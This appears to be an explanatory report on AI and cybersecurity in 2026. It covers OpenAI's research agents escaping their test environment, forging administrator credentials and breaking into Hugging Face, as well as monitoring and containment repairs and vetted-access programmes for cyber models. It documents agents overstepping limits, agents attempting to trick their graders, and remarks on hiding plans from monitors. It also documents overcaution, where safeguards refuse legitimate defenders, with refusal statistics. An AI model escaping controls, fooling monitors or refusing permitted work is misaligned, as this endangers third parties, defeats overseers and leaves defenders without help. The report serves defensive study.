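Many useful controls against fast attacks cost much less than reaching level 5. Some slow attackers down, and others help defenders notice and respond faster.

Short-lived credentials slow attackers' first entry and lateral movement. A credential that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who later finds it in an old file. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that the agents found in a public dataset would probably have been useless if they had lasted only a day. Expiry helps less once agents are inside, because they can pass on a credential within seconds of finding it, and not at all if they take over the system that issues credentials. OpenAI's agents did that in July, when they copied the key that its software service used to sign credentials and made themselves an administrator's credential.

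Separating networks slows lateral movement and the removal of data, because an intruder has to find a way from one network to the next. Exceptions to the separation can provide that way across. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through one such exception, the service that supplied their test machines with software.

Independent layers of defense can slow every stage of an attack. After the July incident, OpenAI argued that several overlapping controls force a group of agents to get past all of them at once. How much this helps depends on whether a failed attempt sends the intruder back to the start. Suppose there are four layers and each attempt to pass one has a one in ten chance of success. If every failure sets off an alarm and gets the intruder thrown out, it will need about 10,000 tries on average, compared with about 40 if it keeps its progress. Agents make thousands of attempts and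 share what they learn, so layers without alarms may delay them by only a few hours.

The layers also have to be truly independent. If one administrator's account controls all four, the intruder needs only that account.

Giving suppliers fewer permissions limits an attacker's ability to get in through their software, as Cathedral did at Anthropic, and limits what the attacker can find afterwards. A company can ask whether its sales software needs to read the staff directory and, if so, whether it needs constant access.

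Meserole applies the same idea to AI agents. An agent is much more dangerous if it can read private data, take in material from strangers and send messages out. A company can reduce the risk by making sure no agent can do all three. This makes agents less useful, since one that answers customers' emails from their account records needs all three abilities. The rule would also suit some ordinary programs. For example, the Hugging Face machines that previewed datasets opened strangers' files, held internal credentials and sent results back to whoever had uploaded the files.

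### Noticing the intruder and responding

Hugging Face detected the July break-in with the help of AI. Its security systems produce many signals every day, most of them harmless. A language model sorts through these signals and helped find the links between them that exposed the intrusion.

Hugging Face then ran AI agents over the log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. That is plausible, because at one minute per action, one person would need about 283 hours and a team of ten would need three or four working days. The list of credentials is the urgent part, because an intruder can come back with any credential the company fails to cancel.

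Elastic also recommends using language models to group alerts, because agents set off so many at once. It reports that its own security team cut the time to sort an alert from 30 minutes to under three. This speed helps only if the model's conclusions are right, and an attacker who expects a model to read the logs can plant text in them to mislead it. Agents in OpenAI's training and tests tried similar tricks on the programs that graded them, though OpenAI says the agents did not alter the logs that its graders and monitors relied on.

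Alerting a person within minutes shortens the response at whatever stage the attack has reached, though it does not slow the attacker. The person also needs the authority to act and a rule for what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's responders let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. For the most serious alerts, the company now expects staff to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July, OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alarm to begin stopping its tests. Under the new rule, it should have taken about half an hour after someone was paged.

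Automatic containment is faster still, because a program can cancel a credential or disconnect a machine within seconds, which stops an intruder from moving to other machines or removing data. The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a company's software checks a million actions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. It will raise 1,000 false alarms daily, and a real intrusion that set off 50 more would account for less than 5 percent of that day's total. If the program disconnected a machine at every alarm, it would interrupt legitimate work up to 1,000 times a day.

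The company could require two unrelated warnings about the same action before the program steps in. If each is wrong one time in a thousand, and their mistakes are unconnected, only about one false alarm a day would remain. But an intruder who set off only one warning would get through. Elastic similarly advises against blocking activity based only on the typical signs of an agent, such as repeating a command that has already worked, and treats these signs as context for other evidence. Many companies now run their own agents, which can leave the same signs.

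The sensible compromise is to automate the steps that are easy to undo. Cancelling an employee's credential by mistake makes them log in again, whereas shutting down a cluster by mistake could take a product offline for every customer. Attackers could also learn to trigger a drastic automatic response, so that the defender's own systems cause the damage.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI's new design assumes that agents will sometimes take over a machine, or even a whole cluster, and tries to stop them from getting any further. Risky code written by a model must run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the real one it runs on. Separate sets of network controls surround the virtual machine and the cluster. High-risk work has no direct or indirect route to the internet except a restricted service that supplies stored copies of web pages. OpenAI also moved the weights of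 the July research model into restricted storage. It is building tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly, to find new gaps first.

The other large change is in monitoring. Before July, OpenAI used AI monitors to read the reasoning and actions of many of its models, but not in the tests that went wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

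This estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The monitors will not have that advantage in the next one. Still, the July agents discussed their plans so openly that even a mediocre monitor should have detected something. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be much harder to monitor.

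By 26 August OpenAI had built more of the network controls and connected the monitors to a system that pages staff. It was still working on better isolation for model-written code and on continuous automated testing, and had not yet met its goal of shutting down severe cases without waiting for a person. It set no public completion dates for the unfinished work. Some research had resumed, some was waiting for upgrades, and the largest planned run of reinforcement learning was on hold. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but a release does not show which repairs are in place.

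OpenAI acknowledges that the repairs have brought significant costs and delays to its research. This is some of the best public evidence of the burden that stronger security places on a leading developer, although part of the delay came from work on the models' behaviour.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need the kind of access that companies are trying to restrict. They may need models without safeguards, as well as a model's reasoning and internal records to find out why it misbehaved, as the researchers from METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Amodei has called for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anyone who stole such an evaluator's credentials would gain the same access.

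RAND lists access that an organisation has approved among the ways to steal weights. Such access can also be misused without anyone taking the weights. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reached the model through access the company had given to a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The contractor was not necessarily an evaluator, but an evaluator's account could be misused in the same way.

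Most evaluators can test a model without a copy of its weights, by sending requests to the company's machines through an account that expires when the test ends and can reach nothing else. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need access to the weights, but they could work on the company's premises, using software that lets them examine the weights without copying them. Both arrangements protect the company better than sending a model to an evaluator's own servers.

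Logging everything an evaluator does makes the evaluator somewhat less independent, because the company can see which problems the evaluator is pursuing and might fix those and neglect others. The company could reduce this risk by giving the detailed logs to a security team that may share them with the people who build the model only during an investigation.

Evaluators also need good security, especially those that work for several developers, as Irregular does for Anthropic and Meta. An attacker who broke into such an evaluator might get access to several companies' models at once.

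### Sharing warnings between companies

An attacker who fails at one AI company can try the same method on another, so a warning from the first company could protect the second. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have voluntarily agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced models. Meserole told Congress that strengthening channels like this one would be faster than creating new institutions.

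Meserole also asked for clearer law. Competitors need to know what they can tell each other under antitrust rules, and export controls may restrict some technical information. Companies that volunteer information to the government want to know whether it could become public. He also asked that the channels carry a few useful warnings instead of a large volume of technical data, which is reasonable because the recipients already have too many alerts.

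Hugging Face is not one of the six members. If it had shared the server name with the other AI companies as soon as it found the name in its evidence, OpenAI might have recognised its own machine before 20 July. Members of a channel that leaves out the companies that host models and datasets will miss some of the most useful warnings.

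## Why safeguards block defenders along with attackers

A penetration tester and a criminal may send an AI company identically worded requests. The company has to answer or refuse each one, and it will sometimes refuse defenders by mistake.

### What each safeguard can see

As one layer of protection, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. The model can take the whole conversation into account, including any files the user has supplied, but it can't check who the user is or get consent from a network's owner.

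Classifiers, which screen requests and answers, are a second layer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how they work on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells to the general public. A small detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a larger classifier. Their combined results determine whether the exchange is blocked. If it is, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's products. The classifiers catch some things that the model's training misses, but they have no more information than the model does about who is asking.

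An AI company that monitors accounts can compare weeks of conversations and find a pattern that no single request reveals, as Anthropic did with the distillation campaigns. But finding a pattern takes time, and the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated was over in less than 10 hours.

Because these layers work separately, removing one may change very little. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login. With its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them. Without the outer filters, which OpenAI removes for approved defenders, it completed 2.0 percent, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 percent. OpenAI picked the hardest cases for this test, so the low figures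 don't show how often the ordinary model turns down everyday security work.

Companies also have to decide what the filters should block. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories and has published how it intended the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, to handle each.

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security software | Block |
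| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, lateral movement | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, studying how malware works | Allow |

Penetration testing is legal work, but Anthropic blocks it here because it can't tell professional testers from the attackers they imitate. "What separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is context," it writes, meaning who is doing the work and who authorised it. Defenders regularly use even some of the prohibited techniques, but Anthropic blocks these because it thinks attackers gain far more from them.

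The form of the code sometimes suggests whether a user is a defender or an attacker. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which are what most companies ship. The rule is sensible because a program's owners usually have its source code and attackers often don't. But it lets attackers search open-source code, which anyone can read, and it blocks security teams that want to check a supplier's software, because they usually have only the compiled version.

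### False blocks when attackers are rare

Even an accurate filter will block many more defenders than attackers if few of its users are attackers. In an example with invented numbers, a company receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the 999,000 legitimate ones. It therefore stops 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

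If the company could reduce the false-block rate to 0.1 percent, the filter would block 999 legitimate requests, about as many as it stops from attackers. This would require a better filter, because making the existing one less sensitive would reduce false blocks but also let more attackers through.

Vetting works differently, by changing which users are filtered. Suppose identity checks clear the users who send 900,000 of the million requests, and only nine of those 900,000 are malicious. The company stops filtering these users and keeps the original filter for everyone else. The other 100,000 requests include 991 malicious ones, or about 1 in 100.

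| Arrangement | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Better filter, 0.1% false blocks | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Original filter, with vetting | 941 | 1,980 | 32% |

Vetting keeps 18,000 legitimate requests from being blocked and lets through about nine more malicious ones. Those nine could matter a lot if vetted users have access to a stronger model. The example also assumes that attackers rarely pass the checks or steal an approved account.

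Small error rates also add up over a long job. If an agent makes 100 requests while checking a company's code, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a false block, the chance of at least one interruption is 87 percent. If the false block rate is 0.1 percent, that chance falls to about 10 percent. Real false blocks cluster, so some sessions would hit several and others none.

A software engineer's angry post, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), describes such an interruption. The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for easy ways to improve the security of a product they were building. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic offers an exemption, but the engineer objected that getting one to secure their own service meant waiting several business days for an answer, handing over an identity document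 and giving up any special arrangement on data retention.

### The refusal of Hugging Face's responders

The most consequential known case came during the July break-in at Hugging Face. The responders first tried to analyse the attack log with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. This meant sending the models large amounts of real evidence, including attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the intruder had used to control machines. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

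The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This worked, and it kept the attacker's data, including the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. That would have been a good reason to use a local model even if the commercial ones had not refused the requests.

Hugging Face did not name the commercial models or say how much time it lost. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, an essay from Cisco's threat research group, says switching models delayed the response but gives no figure. The essay is more convincing about the effect on other organisations. Hugging Face's business includes hosting open-weight models, and it could change models at short notice, while most organisations lack both the hardware and the staff to do so. If their only AI model refused during an incident, they would have to read the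 logs by hand.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. It also wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and sent its feedback to the providers. That seems right. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign uses, so at least by that company's standard, blocking this work is a mistake rather than a policy. The mistake is hard to avoid because a page of attack commands looks much the same whether someone wants to understand them or run them.

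Hugging Face wrote at the time that no usage policy had limited the attacker, while the safeguards of hosted models had blocked the victim. It guessed that the attacker was using either an open-weight model or a jailbroken hosted model, meaning one prompted in a way that gets past its safeguards. Both guesses were wrong, since the agents were OpenAI's own and ran without its classifiers. The case is therefore good evidence of how much a filter can hinder a defender, but no evidence of how easily a criminal could have got the same help.

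### How often models refuse defenders

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI says researchers ran into persistent refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for vetted users, which completed only 57.3 percent of the advanced requests in its test.

The most detailed public measurement covers older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the prompts overall, and rates ranged from 6.6 percent for Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

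The models most often refused the work that defenders need most. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system, which means closing off its weak points, 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, and 18.9 percent of those about incident response. They refused no requests for log analysis, which seems at odds with Hugging Face's experience. The difference is probably that an ordinary log contains little that resembles an attack, whereas Hugging Face's log was a record of an actual attack.

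The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 percent of the others. But Campbell and colleagues found that a prompt's overall meaning predicted refusal much better than the presence of attack words and mentions of permission. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from a numerical summary of the meaning scored 0.827, compared with 0.572 for predictions from those words and mentions alone. The models seem to have refused whatever was generally similar to harmful material, so a defender could not count on avoiding refusals by choosing milder words.

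The models refused students more often when they mentioned that they had permission, rejecting 21.8 percent of those prompts and 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers removed the statement from the refused prompts and tried them again, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Some of that fall may be chance, since retrying only the refused prompts can lower the rate but not raise it.

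There is some reason to distrust claims of authorisation. Anyone can make one, and the spies behind the 2025 campaign did much the same. If attackers make such claims more often than defenders do, a claim is evidence of an attack. But treating it that way leaves an honest user who explains the situation worse off than one who says nothing, and a user has no way to prove the claim within the conversation.

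The 12.2 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for current models. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, counting vague, generic advice as a refusal. Since then, training may have reduced mistaken refusals, but companies have also put stricter filters around their models.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three leading models that refused a request with one introduction and accepted it with another, although the substance was the same. To make refusals more consistent, the paper proposes ignoring the stated purpose and judging a request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how much damage that attack could do, how much it would help a defender, how often legitimate users need it and how technically complex it is. Lying about the purpose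 would then make no difference. This makes the rule fairer, but it doesn't identify who has permission, so a real tester and a criminal would get the same answer.

Models can err just as badly in the attacker's favour. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of agents in settings where its authors thought a model should never help with an attack, including healthcare and the power grid. The models' refusals depended almost entirely on the user's request, and hardly at all on the kind of system they were working in. An agent usually has more evidence about its surroundings than a chatbot, but these agents made little use of it.

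The figures AI companies publish are hard to interpret. Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5 sent users to the older model in under 5 percent of all sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this includes correct blocks, so the rate of false blocks across all users must be lower. The rate for security staff could be far higher, because most people's sessions have nothing to do with hacking. If one session in twenty were security work, a 5 percent rate could mean that every one of those sessions was blocked.

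Fable 5.1 is less restrictive than Fable 5. Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, quotes Anthropic as promising Claude Code users around 60 percent fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Kelly then describes this as 60 percent fewer false positives, but the figure covers all interventions, including correct ones. Anthropic tested false blocks separately, using real sessions that an AI grader had judged to be purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at cyber tasks. The result depends on the grader's judgement, and the grader, like the classifiers, had to infer people's purposes from text.

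### Anthropic's study of misused accounts

A company might learn more from everything an account does than from a single request. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

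They then gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflected the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflected how much the model could contribute to the harm and what kind of access the person had to the model. The last 30 covered actual or possible consequences. Claude graded technical skill from each person's prompts and tools.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare. About two thirds used it to help develop malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement was the technique that most clearly distinguished high-risk users. Stealing stored credentials and exploring a victim's internal network were also much more common among the highest scorers.

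Several signs that investigators traditionally rely on were weak. A person's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of different techniques had a correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It also didn't matter much whether someone used the chat window or a programming agent, and 80 percent had used Claude Code. Attackers no longer need to be experts to get serious help, so a filter that looks for expert language will miss many dangerous users and block many expert defenders.

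Agents may soon make the better signals less reliable too. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of the attack after another and choose its next move. Much of that software ran on the attackers' side, and Anthropic sees only the requests sent to Claude. Once many ordinary criminals have agents that move through networks, lateral movement will no longer identify the most dangerous attackers. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing ways to detect long autonomous sequences of actions instead.

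The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. The study acknowledges that better detection may explain some of this rise. The scoring also gives extra weight to work inside a victim's network, so a link between such work and a high score is partly a result of the scoring method.

The study included only malicious accounts. It can help Anthropic decide which attackers to investigate first, but without a comparison group of penetration testers, it can't show how well any signal separates attackers from defenders. Authorised testers also move laterally and collect credentials, and they increasingly use agents to do so.

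### Why companies accept the false blocks

Anthropic blocks many harmless requests on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also leaves room for error, because a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests within it and nothing dangerous. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It knew this would frustrate users, but did it so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

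The best argument for that choice is that the public would otherwise have had a weaker model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of approved organisations. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the public was never going to get the unrestricted version, and without strict filters people would have had the weaker Opus all the time, instead of only in the 5 percent of sessions where the filters intervene. This argument is persuasive for most users, but less so for security teams, whose work falls largely within that 5 percent.

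OpenAI has also tightened its safeguards, and says those on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its previous models. It acknowledges that this creates friction for harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This makes a false block less disruptive if the weaker model will do the work, but in techtipsy's experience, the older Claude model tried to stop the work too.

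Companies are also cautious out of self-interest, because governments can restrict their models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated the flaw. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was not publicly available again until 1 July. By then the company had found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also raised more false alarms during routine programming.

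After such an experience, a company would understandably prefer thousands of false blocks to one publicised miss, because a miss can take the product off the market, while a false block annoys a customer. The company also doesn't bear all the harm from a false block. If a defender gives up and leaves a flaw unfixed, the harm falls on whoever relies on that software.

### Whether filters slow a determined attacker

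Critics argue that these safeguards do little to stop attackers. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. Open-weight models are not far behind in capability, and anyone can remove their safety training. Cisco Talos adds that attackers often don't need to, because some open models refuse much less to begin with. On this view, strict filters mainly hinder defenders, who have to follow company policy on which models they use.

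The record of misuse doesn't fully support this. Anthropic's 832 accounts were only some of those it banned, and they belonged to people who chose a closed, monitored model for malicious work. The attacker who spent two weeks trying to steal access to the latest models through Perplexity evidently thought those models were worth the effort. But Britain's NCSC has linked the recent rise in attacks partly to cheap open models. Attackers seem to use whatever they can get and prefer the best, so blocking them on one model sends some of them to a worse one.

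How much worse a weaker model performs depends on the task. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's protections removed. Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, succeeded in 98.0 percent of attempts, and Opus 5 in 52.4 percent. That difference would matter to someone who has to break into well-defended software, but it might not matter to someone looking for companies that haven't installed last year's patches.

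The filters on the strongest public models hold up fairly well. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws and never got a complete one from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers produced a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the decisive part. Anthropic hired these testers, and a government agency could spend far longer trying. The UK's AISI had made progress towards a general jailbreak of the earlier Fable 5 in a brief initial test, according to The Hacker News.

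Anthropic concedes that no model is likely to be completely jailbreak-proof, so it is more useful to measure how much a jailbreak costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI compared four leading models on this measure, on the premise that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. An attacker can choose whichever capable model is cheapest to break. One company's strict filter may therefore protect the public less than its test results suggest, while its false blocks still affect all of the company's customers.

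Filters probably work best against people with little skill. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that doctors and engineers learn a moral code during their long training, and that AI gives dangerous abilities to people without such training. Some of them could learn to run an open model without safeguards, but each extra step will make a few give up. Those steps wouldn't stop an intelligence agency, which might already have people who can do the work without AI.

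Saxe would replace most blocking with wide access, monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. That policy would not have blocked Hugging Face's responders. But a company would often close an attacker's account only after the model had helped, and a working exploit remains useful after the account is closed. That risk is reasonable for ordinary code review, which helps attackers little, and Anthropic has moved in this direction by letting Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. The case for wide access is much weaker for building exploits, unless the company knows who the user is.

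## How vetted-access programmes for cyber-capable models work

Under vetted access, an AI company gives a more capable or less restricted model only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. This follows a policy called differential access, in which the company chooses who gets a cyber-capable model, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers.

### Three degrees of access

Policy researchers who developed the idea in 2025 described three approaches. The loosest is to promote access by offering the model to everyone or by encouraging defenders to use it, for example with a subsidy. The second is to manage access by sorting users into tiers and giving more access to the trusted ones. The strictest is to deny access by default and let in only a few chosen defenders. In the extreme case, only the developer and a government would use the model.

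The model's ability matters most in choosing between them. The researchers suggest grading each kind of cyber skill from 0 (none) to 6 (the skill of a well-funded state) and using the highest grade as the model's overall grade. A model that scores 2 at writing malware and 5 at finding flaws would count as a 5. Safeguards can lower the grade, so a developer can sell a filtered version of a model to the public and keep the unfiltered one for a few customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

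The choice also depends on the defenders. A company that makes an operating system can probably use a powerful model well and protect its login, and its fixes reach millions of people. A small water utility may have nobody who could use the model well or protect the login, although an attack on it could cut off a town's water. The researchers would mostly help the utility indirectly, by giving the model to the companies that supply its software and security.

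The more a developer restricts a model to prevent misuse, the greater the risk that defenders will face attacks they had no chance to prepare for. Even if defenders are denied access to the model, a state could build an equally capable one or steal the weights.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes instead that developers build attacking agents but confine them to audited test networks, then use what they learn there to train agents that only defend. This would leave far fewer people to vet. But a test network doesn't contain a real company's forgotten servers and old passwords, and an agent that finds flaws for a defender could usually find them for an attacker too.

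### An application step by step

OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for Daybreak, its current programme, describes how vetting works. Individuals apply through a web page and must already have a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in. Companies apply through a separate intake. Some honest people fail before anyone considers their work, because Daybreak is closed in some regions and people whose employer manages their account can't turn on the required security setting. Those with employer-managed accounts depend on the employer to apply.

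The applicant next goes through an identity check. It can establish that they are a real person, but a criminal can pass with borrowed documents, or with genuine ones if they are unknown to the police. The check is still useful because people behave more carefully when a company knows their name. It can also wrongly turn defenders away. OpenAI doesn't explain the checks behind a refusal, and its support staff can't overturn one.

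Verifying a user's purpose is the hardest step. OpenAI requires users to work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and it asks for legal attestations. A false attestation could ruin a consultant's reputation and business, but that risk would hardly deter a foreign intelligence officer. To check properly, OpenAI would have to contact the owner of every network its users test, which is impractical for a programme with thousands of members.

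OpenAI then assigns the applicant to a tier. The refusals continue if the tier is too low, and OpenAI takes on risk without any benefit if it is too high. A tier that suits someone's usual work can still be wrong for an occasional task. For example, an incident responder who normally reads logs may need to run an exploit once to confirm how an intruder got in.

Approved users still face limits. When OpenAI described its tiers in May, it said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft, stealth, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. A penetration tester's contract can authorise most of these activities, so enforcing such rules still requires distinguishing authorised work from attacks, a judgement that ordinary filters often get wrong.

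Logging lets the AI company check later what users did, but many security teams don't want their work recorded. Their requests may contain a victim's data or details of unfixed flaws, which would make the logs worth stealing. In April OpenAI warned that it might give less access to its more permissive models to customers whose data it doesn't keep, and to those who use the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI sees less of what they do.

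Review means checking those records for misuse and signs of account takeover. Hardware keys make account theft harder because a thief who knows the password can't log in without the device, but they don't help if an intruder controls a computer where the user is already logged in. OpenAI also encourages customers to let an automatic reviewer check an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out, which could prevent some harm that log review would find only afterwards.

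A programme can remove a user's access quickly, but the user keeps any exploit the model has already written. Defenders removed by mistake may lose the model in the middle of an investigation. In Daybreak, someone who loses approval because of a security setting has to fix the setting, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success.

### OpenAI's programme from February to November

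OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme as a pilot on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests blocked, and invited teams could get more permissive models.

In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer requests and able to analyse compiled programs without their source code. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers had access to it.

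OpenAI released the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure in May. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to outperform the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber task. OpenAI intended most defenders to use GPT-5.5 with fewer filters, and to ask for GPT-5.5-Cyber only if GPT-5.5 still refused requests in work such as penetration testing.

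An update in June made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable as well as more permissive. CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners could use it. OpenAI also let security companies build GPT-5.5, with its reduced filters, into the products and services they sell. Until then, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, approved organisations had mostly used OpenAI's cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test. This change could benefit many customers who would never apply for access themselves, but it also puts another company between OpenAI and the users whose purposes OpenAI wants to know.

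In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and simulated attacks. Red members got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was far more likely to help than the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not better at everything. In OpenAI's tests, it did worse than Sol at finding and reporting flaws in a codebase, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. On a difficult exploit-writing test, Sol did best within the standard limit on the number of steps.

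GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a bigger advance. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that it outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Astra was OpenAI's strongest general model when GPT-6 Cyber was built. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also produced working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software.

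OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to selected Red customers and said the rest would get it over the following weeks. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. Customers need separate approval to use the model and must connect from internet addresses that OpenAI has allowed.

| Access in November 2026 | Models that refuse less | Intended work |
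|---|---|---|
| No approval | None | General use |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Code review, malware analysis, investigating incidents |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra | Simulated attacks, exploit development |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber | The most advanced vulnerability research and exploit development |

In February, verified users mainly got fewer mistaken blocks. By November, users with the highest approval could get a model better at attacking software than the one it was built from. Admitting the wrong person therefore matters more than it did, and so does rejecting an applicant, because the ordinary version is no longer a close substitute.

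### How the Critical rating delayed and limited Astra

OpenAI decides how tightly to restrict a model partly by rating how dangerous its abilities are. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to sell the model. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

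A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

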